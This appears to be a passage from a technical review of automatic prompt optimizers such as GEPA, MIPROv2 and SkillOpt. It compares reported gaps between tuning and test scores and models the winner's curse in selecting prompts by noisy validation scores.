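If the training and validation sets are separate, GEPA never shows its reflector the validation examples. However, it uses candidates' scores on those examples to choose which candidates can become parents and which one to return.

An optional procedure called merging adds a third. It combines two candidates with a common ancestor by taking the revised steps from each. If both revised the same step, GEPA keeps the version from the candidate with the higher validation score. Merging is on by default in DSPy and off by default in the separate GEPA library.

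Parent selection could in principle pass on far more information about the validation set than the final choice does. Choosing one parent from a pool of 20 candidates carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Over 100 rounds, these choices could carry more than 400 bits, compared with at most 12 in TextGrad's validated runs. The true amount is probably much smaller, because GEPA picks parents partly at random and starts with only one candidate.

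When Myles and colleagues optimized prompts for the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, using the same model as the reflector gave a much higher validation score than using the far stronger GPT-5. But on the main test set, a yes-or-no task, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose only from 51.1% with the original prompt to 52.1% after optimization. They suggest that the prompt may have overfitted to the validation notes, though they did not run a separate experiment to confirm this.

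Most of GEPA's rollouts go to validation. Each round uses six rollouts on feedback examples, three for the parent and three for the revision. In the HotpotQA experiment, validating each accepted revision took 300 more rollouts, the same number as 50 rounds of feedback. The total budget of 6,871 rollouts was enough to fully score at most 22 candidates, including the starting program.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback examples, or about 13 to 123 rounds, to find its best prompts. On one task, GEPA matched the best validation score of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, after six of these rollouts. This was a single round, in which the reflector read only three examples.

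Agrawal and colleagues suggest using smaller validation sets, or only part of the set each time, to save rollouts. This would let GEPA try more prompts with the same budget, but each score would be less reliable.

### How to divide the examples

DSPy's general guide suggests starting with 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation when optimizing prompts, but GEPA's developers recommend 80% for training and 20% for validation if there are more than 200 examples, and equal halves if there are fewer. With 300 examples, the number DSPy recommends aiming for, the validation set would have 240 examples under the first rule and 60 under the second.

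The difference comes from how the optimizers use the data. MIPROv2 needs some successful runs and a summary from the training set, but it mostly compares combinations on the validation set. GEPA's reflector learns from the training examples, so a larger training set gives it more kinds of failure to learn from.

GEPA still needs reliable validation scores to choose the right prompt. If a prompt's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 examples and about 3.2 points on 240. DSPy's implementation of GEPA comes with instructions to use the smallest validation set that still represents the task, so that GEPA can explore more candidates. But choosing among more candidates with noisier scores makes the winner's curse worse.

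Leaving out the validation set is riskier still, because GEPA then uses the training set for both feedback and selection. DSPy logs a warning that the prompts will overfit. Using GEPA this way is useful when the developer only wants good solutions to the training tasks, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they generated code for specialized processors. The 80/20 split does not include a test set, so a developer whose prompt has to work on new inputs must set test examples aside before splitting the data.

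## How large are the reported gaps between tuning data and test data?

Published gaps between tuning and test scores range from almost nothing to about 20 points, partly because researchers measure them differently. Some compare one prompt's training and test accuracy, and others compare the gain on validation data with the gain on test data. A few report only that the optimized prompt did worse on the test set than the starting prompt.

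### Training and test accuracy in OPRO and LCP

Yang and colleagues report gaps of 5 to 20 points between training and test accuracy for OPRO. Some of these gaps are on BIG-Bench Hard tasks with about 50 training examples, where an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points. Chance could explain a 5-point gap on one such task, but not gaps in the same direction on many tasks. They suggest that a larger training set and fewer rounds might reduce the overfitting.

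Some instructions from early rounds had smaller gaps. "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2% on the GSM8K training problems and 76.3% on the test problems. On a task about sports, an instruction from the fourth round scored 88.0% on the training set and 84.5% on the test set.

Gaps this small can exist without any optimization. The plain instruction "Let's solve the problem" scored 64.4% in training and 60.8% on the test set, a larger gap than "Let's do the math!" had. With these figures, the improvement over the plain instruction was 1.7 points smaller in training than on the test set. But the optimization run started from a training accuracy of 60.5% for the plain instruction, and with that baseline the improvement was 2.2 points larger in training.

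In *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) reported no overfitting with their optimizer, LCP. In each round, the reflector writes ten candidates, each based on the common causes of three failures. The program ranks these and earlier prompts by training accuracy. The reflector then compares the best three with the worst three and writes a new prompt. Li and colleagues tested LCP on 17 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with Claude 3 Sonnet, using 50 training examples and 200 test examples per task. They had no validation set because each task has only 250 examples.

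Their main results contain only test accuracies, so they do not show the size of the gap. The prompt with the highest training accuracy had higher test accuracy than the prompt from the last round on nine tasks and lower on eight, and it averaged 2.6 points higher. High training scores therefore pointed to slightly better prompts, as in OPRO's experiments, but they may still have overstated test accuracy.

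### Do examples or instructions generalize better?

DSPy's guide warns that demonstrations tend to overfit more than instructions. But according to Agrawal and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), observed that chosen examples tended to generalize better than optimized instructions. It also found that optimized instructions helped mainly when they contained text resembling worked examples.

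Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison for GEPA and other optimizers, plotting the gap between tuning and test scores for the prompts each one returned. They concluded that GEPA's instructions now have a smaller gap than prompts with optimized examples, although their discussion does not give the sizes of the gaps. They suggest this is because newer models are better at following instructions and learning from their own mistakes. Testing that explanation would require running the same optimizers with older models.

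With GPT-4.1 mini, MIPROv2 had an average test score of 57.1 when it tuned only instructions and 58.7 when it also added demonstrations. The gain came entirely from HotpotQA, where demonstrations raised the score from 38.0 to 58.0. On the other five benchmarks, the version without demonstrations scored about 2 points higher on average. GEPA used only instructions and scored higher than both versions, so how an optimizer writes instructions seems to matter more than whether it adds examples.

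### GEPA's benchmarks and the programs that got worse

Differences between the validation and test data also affect the gaps in these experiments. The table shows Agrawal and colleagues' split of each benchmark and the test scores with the smaller model, Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Feedback / validation / test examples | Starting program | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
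| HotpotQA | 150 / 300 / 300 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (obeying precise output rules) | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 86.3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45 / 45 / 30, with five attempts per test problem | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
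| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The AIME tuning problems date from 2022 to 2024 and the test problems from 2025, as in Mitra and Mahmud's mathematics run, so a difference in difficulty could affect the gap. IFBench has a larger shift, because its test contains 58 types of output rule deliberately excluded from the tuning data. An optimizer can tune a prompt to satisfy the old rules without improving its results on the new ones. In the other four benchmarks, all three sets come from the same source.

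These shifts make inflation hard to interpret, but two programs can still be compared on the same test. Several optimized programs did worse than the program they started from. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's AIME score from 27.3% to 20.0%, or from 41 to 30 right answers in 150 attempts. The relative drop is large, but the attempts cover only 30 problems, and the loss equals about two problems' worth of attempts. MIPROv2 also lost 2.1 points on LiveBench-Math and 0.7 on IFBench.

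On IFBench, GEPA with merging lost 8.7 points with Qwen3 8B but gained 8.2 with GPT-4.1 mini, where it beat every other optimizer, so the new output rules cannot fully explain the loss. Agrawal and colleagues attribute merging's weak results with Qwen3 8B to its timing and its share of the rollouts, which they set the same way for both models.

With GPT-4.1 mini, TextGrad also scored 2.7 points below the starting program on AIME, and MIPROv2 without demonstrations scored 0.7 points below it. GEPA without merging improved on the starting program in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. These results include only test scores, so they do not show whether the programs that got worse had scored higher than the starting program in validation.

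### Average gains of 7.9 and 5.2 points

Mitra and Mahmud report every prompt's gain on both the tuning data and the test data. They used GPT-5 as the reflector, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 mini as task models. They tested hearsay, AIME, IFBench, PUPA and six subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The optimizer ran for at most three rounds, and 17 of 19 runs returned an edited prompt.

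On average, these 17 prompts gained 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, an overstatement of 2.7 points. For the MMLU subjects, the gains were 2.9 and 2.6 points. For the other tasks, they were 15.0 and 8.9, so the overstatement was 6.1 points. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, and in three of these, test accuracy fell by one question. (Parts of the paper say that the test gain was 61% of the validation gain and that there were four such reversals, but its tables give 66% and three.)

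The gaps in individual runs varied widely around the averages. On hearsay with GPT-4.1 mini, the validation gain was 20 points and the test gain was 2. On IFBench with the same model, the validation gain was 14.3 points and the test gain was 23.8. The test gain exceeded the validation gain in six of the 17 runs, including both in which validation accuracy fell.

This is not surprising with validation sets of 14 to 32 examples, since one answer on a set of 25 is worth 4 points. Nine of the runs returned the prompt with the best validation score, and the other eight returned the last prompt. Choosing the best score should inflate the validation gain more, but the average overstatement was 1.2 points in those nine runs and 4.3 in the other eight. With so few runs on different tasks and models, this comparison cannot show which rule is better.

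The reflector's access to validation items could also have increased the validation gains. In a smaller experiment on hearsay, Mitra and Mahmud continued from the same first-round prompt ten times, and in five of these runs the reflector never read any validation items. In those five, validation accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points and test accuracy fell by 5.7, compared with a rise of 4.8 and a fall of 5.3 in the other five. The gap between the validation and test changes was therefore about 8 points without access and 10 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the gap in this experiment did not depend on the reflector reading validation items.

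### Many answers change, but few improve on balance

Accuracy can barely change even when a new prompt changes many answers, because the answers it fixes and the ones it breaks offset each other. On hearsay with GPT-4o-mini, Mitra and Mahmud found that the new prompt fixed 8 of the 49 test answers and broke 9. With GPT-4.1 mini, it fixed 7 and broke 6. Accuracy moved by only 2 points each time, but 35% of the answers in the first case and 27% in the second changed between right and wrong.

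The same happened on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, where 54 of 393 answers changed for a net gain of eight. In five of the nine task-model pairs, total changes were at least five times the net change. Random variation in the model's output probably accounts for only a few of these changes. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench test items, one outcome changed, compared with ten with an edited prompt.

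These counts also help show which test gains are reliable. If a new prompt were neither better nor worse overall, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a repair or a new mistake. With 17 changes, the net gain or loss would typically be about √17, or four answers. The hearsay results, a loss of one answer and a gain of one, are well within that range.

By the same calculation, only two of the nine combinations gained more than twice the typical chance difference. GPT-4.1 mini gained 10 answers on PUPA and lost none, and on IFBench it gained 12 and lost two. The average test gain of 5.2 points combines these two clear gains with many results that could be due to chance.

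### GEPA and SkillOpt on two current models

Giummarra and colleagues used larger test sets, with 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They compared GEPA with SkillOpt, which edits a skill, a document of instructions that accompanies the prompt. SkillOpt keeps an edit only if the result scores higher on validation than the best version so far. The task models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and the reflector was Claude Opus 4.8.

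The table includes the seven runs whose validation and test gains use the same measure. Depending on the run, this is exact match, a score for overlap with the correct answer (F1), or a composite that also counts formatting and completed calls. The table omits the eighth run, GEPA on MATH-500 with Qwen, because its validation gain of 5.1 points is on the composite and its test gain of 7.6 points is on exact match, so the difference between them would be meaningless.

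| Optimizer and task | Task model | Measure | Validation gain | Test gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | DeepSeek | Composite | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | Qwen | F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | DeepSeek | Composite | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | DeepSeek | F1 | 0.8 | −6.2 | 7.0 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | Qwen | F1 | 15.6 | −3.2 | 18.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | DeepSeek | Exact match | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
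| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | Qwen | Exact match | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

SkillOpt's 15.6-point gain in validation became a 3.2-point loss on the test. The loss is real, but the 18.8-point gap is not a reliable measure of overfitting because the two changes have different reference points. The starting point in validation included a one-line skill that the test baseline did not. It scored 62.0, while the test baseline scored 82.2, and chance is very unlikely to produce a 20-point difference with 100 validation questions. The final skill's validation score was not inflated, since it scored 77.6 in validation and 78.9 on the test.

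SkillOpt's loss with DeepSeek is easier to explain, because the only edit it accepted told the task model to include qualifiers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This probably helped on a few validation questions whose reference answers included such details. On the test set, the answers became longer and matched the reference answers less well.

GEPA's MATH-500 prompt had the opposite effect. It told DeepSeek to output only the final answer in the required format, which is useful for almost any problem. It fixed 18 test answers and broke four. With the starting prompt, DeepSeek had reached the output limit without giving a usable answer in 12 of the 18 cases, and had given the right answer in the wrong format in the other six. The gain carried over to new problems, but Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the new prompt corrected a demonstrable error in reasoning.

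For the DeepSeek runs, they also estimated how large a validation gain luck alone could produce. They took the score difference between the selected candidate and the starting prompt on each validation example, shifted these differences so that they averaged zero, and randomly reversed their signs. They did this once for each candidate the optimizer had tested, kept the best average, and repeated the process 20,000 times. For GEPA on MATH-500, luck produced a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and the actual gain was 6.0. This was the only one of the four DeepSeek gains above its 95% limit, and the only one that clearly carried over to the test. SkillOpt also gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, but luck typically produced 6.2 because SkillOpt had tested 20 edits on only 50 problems.

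Even these test results each come from a single search. Giummarra and colleagues ran the complete Qwen experiment twice, and three of the four optimized texts were different the second time. SkillOpt's loss on HotpotQA was 0.3 points in one run and 3.2 in the other, although the baseline score was the same in both.

### A 28-point drop with 30 training examples

The largest reported loss is in *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), a study of how the parts of a prompt optimizer interact. With GPT-4o-mini as the task model, the starting prompt solved 62.4% of 50 test problems from GSM8K-Hard, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. After Singh's own version of GEPA optimized the prompt on 30 training problems, accuracy averaged 34.0% over five random seeds. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, arguing that a few similar failures in a small training set can push the prompt toward a narrow strategy.

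The training scores do not fit well with overfitting as the cause of the drop. An overfitted prompt should score much higher in training than on the test. In the one run for which Singh reports training scores, the starting prompt solved only 33.3% of the training problems, and GEPA's prompt reached 40.0% by the third round. That is only 6 points above the average test accuracy, less than the standard error of a score on 30 problems.

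The starting prompt scored 33% in training and 62% on the test, a difference that Singh does not explain. Chance would produce a difference this large only a little more than 1% of the time. The two evaluations may have used different scaffolds (the fixed text and answer format around the prompt), which could explain it. If the starting prompt solves about 33% of the problems under the optimizer's scaffold, then 34.0% is not a drop. Singh also warns that some of the other training scores are impossible with 30 problems.

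Scaffolds had a large effect on this task. Without any optimization, a fixed prompt with a structured arithmetic procedure solved 70.0% of the test problems. With a scaffold that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the program solved 71.1% before MIPROv2 optimized it and 68.9% afterward. An edit that stopped the task model from writing out its steps could therefore cause a large loss, but on both training and test problems.

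A small training set was not enough to cause the drop either. On a set of logic problems, also with 30 training examples, the prompts scored 79.2% both before and after GEPA. With Llama 3.1 8B and only 12 training examples, GEPA reached 71.1% on arithmetic, about the same as the starting prompt. The results are a good reason to compare an optimized prompt with a simple fixed one, but they are weak evidence that GEPA overfits by 28 points.

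### Which figures can be compared?

| Source | What the figure measures | Size | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, OPRO | Training accuracy minus test accuracy | Often 5 to 20 points | Does not subtract the starting prompt's gap |
| Li and colleagues, LCP | Test accuracy of two selection rules | 2.6 points in favor of the best training score | Not a gap between tuning and test data |
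| Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA | Best validation score compared with test score | Smaller for GEPA's instructions, in a plot | Shifts in AIME and IFBench add to the gap |
| Mitra and Mahmud | Validation gain minus test gain | 2.7 points on average | The reflector read some validation items |
| Giummarra and colleagues | Validation gain minus test gain | 0 to 2.1 points for GEPA, 2.4 to 18.8 for SkillOpt | SkillOpt's validation baseline includes a skill |
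| Singh, MAGE | Test accuracy before and after optimization | A loss of 28.4 points | The starting prompt's training and test scores disagree |

Mitra and Mahmud's average and Giummarra and colleagues' GEPA results both measure overstatement, and both are much smaller than the overstatements of 12 to 20 points for the research agent and for Hu and Tang's GEPA runs with 16 validation examples. This could be because Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer tried at most three candidates and Giummarra and colleagues' GEPA runs used 100 validation examples. But the tasks, models and starting prompts also differed, so measuring the effect of either choice requires experiments that change only that choice.

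## How much of the gap comes from picking the best of several noisy scores?

The winner's curse grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of validation questions. In the earlier TREC example, four independent rewrites each had a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of them scored about 63% on 16 questions. On 256 questions, the best of the four would score only about 53%. With 16 such rewrites and 16 questions, the best would score about 72%.

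The effect is well known outside prompt optimization. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, Smith and Winkler introduced it in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Picking the prompt with the highest score is still reasonable, but it is a mistake to use that same score as an estimate of how good the prompt is.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang built a statistical model to work out how much.

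### A model of one round

The model describes one round of their loop, in which the reflector writes K candidates and the program compares each with the current prompt on the same n validation questions. It splits the measured gain of candidate k over the current prompt into three parts:

measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

- Δₖ is the true effect, the gain that the candidate would show on an unlimited supply of questions.
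- c is the error that all candidates share. If the current prompt happens to get two more of the 16 questions right than its true accuracy warrants, every candidate's gain comes out two questions too low.
- ηₖ is the candidate's own error, its good or bad luck on these particular questions.

The model treats all three as independent draws from normal distributions. On a fresh validation set, which no earlier decision has used, both errors average zero. The shared error cannot change which candidate comes first, because it moves all the scores by the same amount. The winner's curse therefore comes from the candidates' own errors. The measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

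(1 − h²) σ κ

where

- s is the standard deviation of the true effects within a round;
- v is the variance of a candidate's own error on a single question, so that its variance on n questions is v/n;
- σ = √(s² + v/n) is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round;
- h² = s²/σ² is the fraction of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences;
- κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

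On average, the winner's measured gain is σκ above the mean of its round. A fraction h² of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. Animal breeders use the same formula, because the offspring of the best animals inherit only part of their parents' advantage.

### A worked example

Suppose that the reflector writes four candidates, that their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that v is 0.05. This value of v means that any two candidates differ in whether they get a question right on about 10% of the questions. With 16 validation questions, the calculation is:

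1. The variance of a candidate's own error is 0.05/16 = 0.0031, which is a standard deviation of 5.6 points.
2. σ = √(0.02² + 0.0031) = 0.059, or 5.9 points.
3. h² = 0.02²/0.059² = 0.11.
4. The overstatement is 0.89 × 5.9 × 1.03 = 5.4 points.

The table repeats this for larger validation sets, with all leads and errors in percentage points.

| Validation questions | Candidate's own error | h² | Winner's measured lead over its round | Real lead | Overstatement |
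|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

A larger set of questions shrinks the measured lead by reducing the luck in it, and raises the real lead by helping the program pick a better candidate more often. If the program knew the true effects, it would pick the best of the four, which would be 2.1 points above average, so 256 questions are enough to get most of the available benefit.

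Giummarra and colleagues used a rougher formula that replaces κ with √(2 ln K), which is accurate only for very large numbers of candidates. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45, but the correct value is about 1.87. This is why their formula gave 8.3 points for the luck in SkillOpt's MATH-500 gain, while their simulation gave a median of 6.2.

Rewrites of one prompt also tend to get the same questions right, which leaves less room for luck. In Hu and Tang's runs, around half of the variance in a measured gain came from the shared error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which pools of 105 to 111 text classification prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so far that it was worse than no correction. The same study found that, on one task, the best of 100 prompts on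 100 items scored 8.8 points above its true accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with so few effectively independent prompts, because even four independent prompts would produce an average bias of only about 5 points on 100 items.

### Checking the model on 600 unseen questions

To test the model, Hu and Tang needed estimates of the true effects. They ran the loop with small Qwen models on TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K and scored every candidate, including the rejected ones, on 600 questions that the loop never used. This gave them 55 to 152 candidates for each combination of models, task and software.

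They then divided the 600 questions at random into a small pretend validation set and a remainder. They picked the candidate that did best on the pretend set and checked how much of its lead over the other candidates it kept on the remainder. They repeated this 200 times for each of nine combinations and for validation sets of 8 to 256 questions.

With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the combination. The model's predictions of this percentage were off by 6.4 percentage points on average. The average error fell to 3.4 points when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the one they had observed. The normal distribution does worse because a few catastrophic rewrites make the candidates look more different from one another than most of them are.

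This is good evidence that the formula has the right form, but it is not a prediction from outside data, because the values of s and v came from the same runs. A more demanding test estimated h² in each round using only the scores the loop had logged so far. These estimates were off by 0.10 on average. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and multiplying them by the estimated h² reduced the error to 0.6 points. The estimates from single runs varied a lot, so the correction works better for an average over many runs than for one prompt.

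### Most later rewrites make the prompt worse

The 600-question scores also show how good the rewrites were before any selection. The first rewrite replaces a one-sentence prompt and often improves on it, at least on TREC. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the prompt they were meant to replace. The table lists seven of the twelve combinations, with the average change in accuracy for each, in points.

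| Reflector | Task model and task | First-round rewrites that helped | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect of later rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same model, TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same model, Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same model, GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same model, TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 75% | 9% | −11.0 |
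| Qwen3.5-4B | Same model, TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same model, Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 |

Using a stronger reflector made little difference. For Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of these models, essentially all of the gain from a 20-round run came in the first round.

Bad rewrites make the winner's curse worse because they pass the acceptance gate only when noise inflates their measured gain. Suppose a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current prompt and the standard error of its measured gain is also 5 points. It passes the gate 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is too high by 7.6 points on average, so the log shows an average improvement of 2.6 points instead of a 5-point loss.

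ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, counted such mistakes in a similar loop. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters rewrote their own prompts, and the program kept every edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. In one version, no large improvement was available and the task model's answers varied randomly from run to run. The loop still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on 120 other problems. The weakest model also lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their first experiments, but not when they repeated them with new seeds and a plan written in advance. The loss of accuracy does not always occur, so it is less well established than the finding that the loop accepts many useless edits.

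### Reusing the validation set

The formula assumes a new validation set in every round, but most optimizers reuse the same one. After the first accepted edit, the current prompt is one that was chosen partly because it got lucky on those questions, so every later candidate has to beat an inflated score.

Suppose that the current prompt has a true accuracy of 50% but got 10 of the 16 validation questions right. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 56% would get about 9 right on average, so the gate rejects this better prompt unless its score is also lucky. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It may keep out bad rewrites, which also have to beat the inflated score, but it may also block real improvements. The effect is weaker if new candidates get lucky on the same questions as the current prompt, as a light rewrite might.

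Their data fit this account. In 32 runs with 16 validation questions, validation scores overstated the gains from the first round's accepted edits by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The agreement holds only for the average. On Banking77, the observed overstatement was 12.9 points and the predicted one was 7.0. For edits that replaced an already selected prompt, the overstatement was 5.2 points, although the formula for a fresh set gives 9.7.

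Each later edit adds less inflation, but the total keeps growing. With 16 questions, the current prompt's inflation exceeded the starting prompt's by an average of 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 points over rounds 11 to 20. With 256 questions, the difference was still only 1.7 points in the later rounds.

It is less clear whether lock-in makes the optimizer miss real improvements. In Hu and Tang's runs with 256 questions, 61% of candidates in the first round scored higher than the current prompt on the validation set, but only 1.7% did in rounds 11 to 20. On the 600 unseen questions, 16% of these late candidates scored higher than the current prompt. Nearly all of their leads were smaller than 1.8 points, which is about the standard error, so many of them may not have been better.

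Drawing new validation questions in every round would remove lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with three seeds and 64 questions per round. The loop accepted 33 edits instead of 16, and the final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. One small experiment isn't conclusive, but the result makes sense if most rewrites are harmful, because each new set of questions gives them another opportunity to be accepted by chance.

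### How much GEPA and MIPROv2 overstate their gains

Hu and Tang then measured the overstatement in two widely used optimizers. Qwen3.5-4B was the task model, and Qwen3.8-27B was the reflector. Each run had a feedback set of 256 examples and a validation set of 16, 64 or 256. The test set was the 600 unseen questions. GEPA stopped after 1,000 rollouts. MIPROv2 wrote 16 instructions and searched among them for 24 trials, without adding demonstrations. Every figure is an average over five seeds.

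This design almost completely rules out the other two sources of a gap. The validation and test questions come from the same shuffled pool, so one set can be harder than the other only by chance. The reflector never reads either set, so any examples it copies into the prompt should help equally on both. A few TREC questions appear twice in the pool, but too few to matter. The remaining gap comes from selecting on validation scores and from chance in the starting prompt's score on a small validation set.

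In a second experiment, GEPA started from a prompt it had optimized earlier instead of from one sentence. These runs lasted 2,750 rollouts on TREC and 2,000 on Banking77. The table shows the gains in points for the smallest and largest validation sets.

| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | Validation gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Validation gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
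|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, its own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

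With 16 validation items, about half of GEPA's validation gain on TREC carried over to held-out data, and almost none of its gain on Banking77 did. On GSM8K, where the starting prompt already solved 95% of the problems, GEPA's prompt scored 6.2 points higher than the starting prompt on validation but slightly lower on held-out data. With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

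The runs that started from an already optimized prompt are closer to what a developer faces after the first round of tuning. These prompts had little left to gain, but their validation scores rose by 25 points on both tasks. On TREC, only about a sixteenth of that rise was real. A developer who saw only the validation scores could not tell these runs from the ones that started from a one-sentence prompt, where a large gain was partly real.

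In the GEPA comparison, the small sets made each score noisier and also left more rollouts for testing new candidates. At 1,000 rollouts, GEPA had called the reflector about 40 times with 16 items but only three to five times with 256. In longer runs of 2,250 rollouts, its pool grew to 91 candidates with 16 items and to 9 with 256. In those runs, the overstatement on TREC was 26.5 points with 16 items and −1.9 with 256, and on Banking77 it was 18.8 and 3.7.

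MIPROv2 gives the cleaner comparison because it writes all its instructions before it uses any validation scores. For each seed, it chose from practically the same 16 instructions whether it had 16 validation items or 256. On TREC, the overstatement was 5.5 points with 16 items and 0.7 with 256. On Banking77, it was 6.6 and 2.4. The Banking77 difference could be due to chance, but on TREC the only plausible explanation is noisier selection. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 returned the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

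The formula predicts the general pattern for both optimizers but not the exact amounts. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. In the 2,250-rollout TREC runs with 16 items, the formula predicted 14.1 points and the measured value was 26.5. This is probably because GEPA also uses validation scores to choose parents. A candidate can inherit wording that happens to suit the 16 validation questions, so luck builds up over several generations, while the formula treats the whole pool as a single round. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 items, the formula predicted too much, 9.0 points instead of 5.5, partly because it does not allow for ties.

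### Other optimizers and larger validation sets

Other studies find the same kind of bias, though it is usually smaller. *SPLICE* (2026) introduces an optimizer that also chooses parents by their validation scores. In one experiment on SST-5, where the model rates the sentiment of sentences on a five-step scale, the validation score rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, but the test score rose only from 56.2% for the starting prompt to 56.3% for the returned prompt. *SPLICE* attributes the difference between these gains to selection on noise.

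Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested prompts for mathematics and law questions, using eleven models and two methods of prompt search. They scored the candidates left at the end of each search on a separate set of questions. The best score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a reference value, which was a weighted average over all the remaining candidates with nearly equal weights. Part of this difference is not luck, because a winner that is truly better than the others also scores above that average. The winner's curse in these experiments is therefore probably smaller than the published figures.

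Hu and Tang tested only small models, with no reflector larger than 27 billion parameters, on short tasks with fixed scoring rules. They did not test agents or programming tasks. If an agent's behavior or a judge's score varies from run to run, that variation adds noise to each candidate's score, and Hu and Tang's model then predicts a larger winner's curse. That fits the explanation Lumer and colleagues gave for their research agent's gap.

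This overstatement doesn't affect GEPA's published results, because Agrawal and colleagues reported scores on separate test sets that played no part in choosing the prompts. Their validation sets were also mostly much larger than 16 examples. If the values from the worked example applied to their HotpotQA runs, with 300 validation questions and 22 candidates, the formula would give an overstatement of 1.3 points in the validation score. For their AIME runs, with 45 validation problems and the same number of candidates, it would give about 5.5 points. Both figures could be nearly twice as high if the overstatement exceeded the formula's estimate by as much as it did on TREC.

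## Do optimizers copy training answers into the prompt, and does it raise scores?

Optimizers sometimes copy training answers into the prompt, but this raises scores only on some tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments, copying could not widen the gap. The clearest case of copying is the research agent, whose optimized prompt is nearly half training questions and their answers.

### How the research agent's prompt filled up with answers

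Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to optimize two prompts together, one for an orchestrator that plans the research and structures the report, and one for a researcher that searches a fixed collection of news articles. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the reflector was GPT-5.5.

Questions from the same source article are all in the same set. The 24 training questions cover 12 topics, the 24 validation questions cover 12 others, and the 500 test questions cover 254 more. An answer copied from the training set therefore cannot directly answer a validation or test question.

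A report gets a reward of zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, its reward is a weighted average of four citation scores, which measure whether the links work (25%), whether the cited pages are relevant (30%), whether they support the claims (30%) and whether the citations are numbered correctly (15%).

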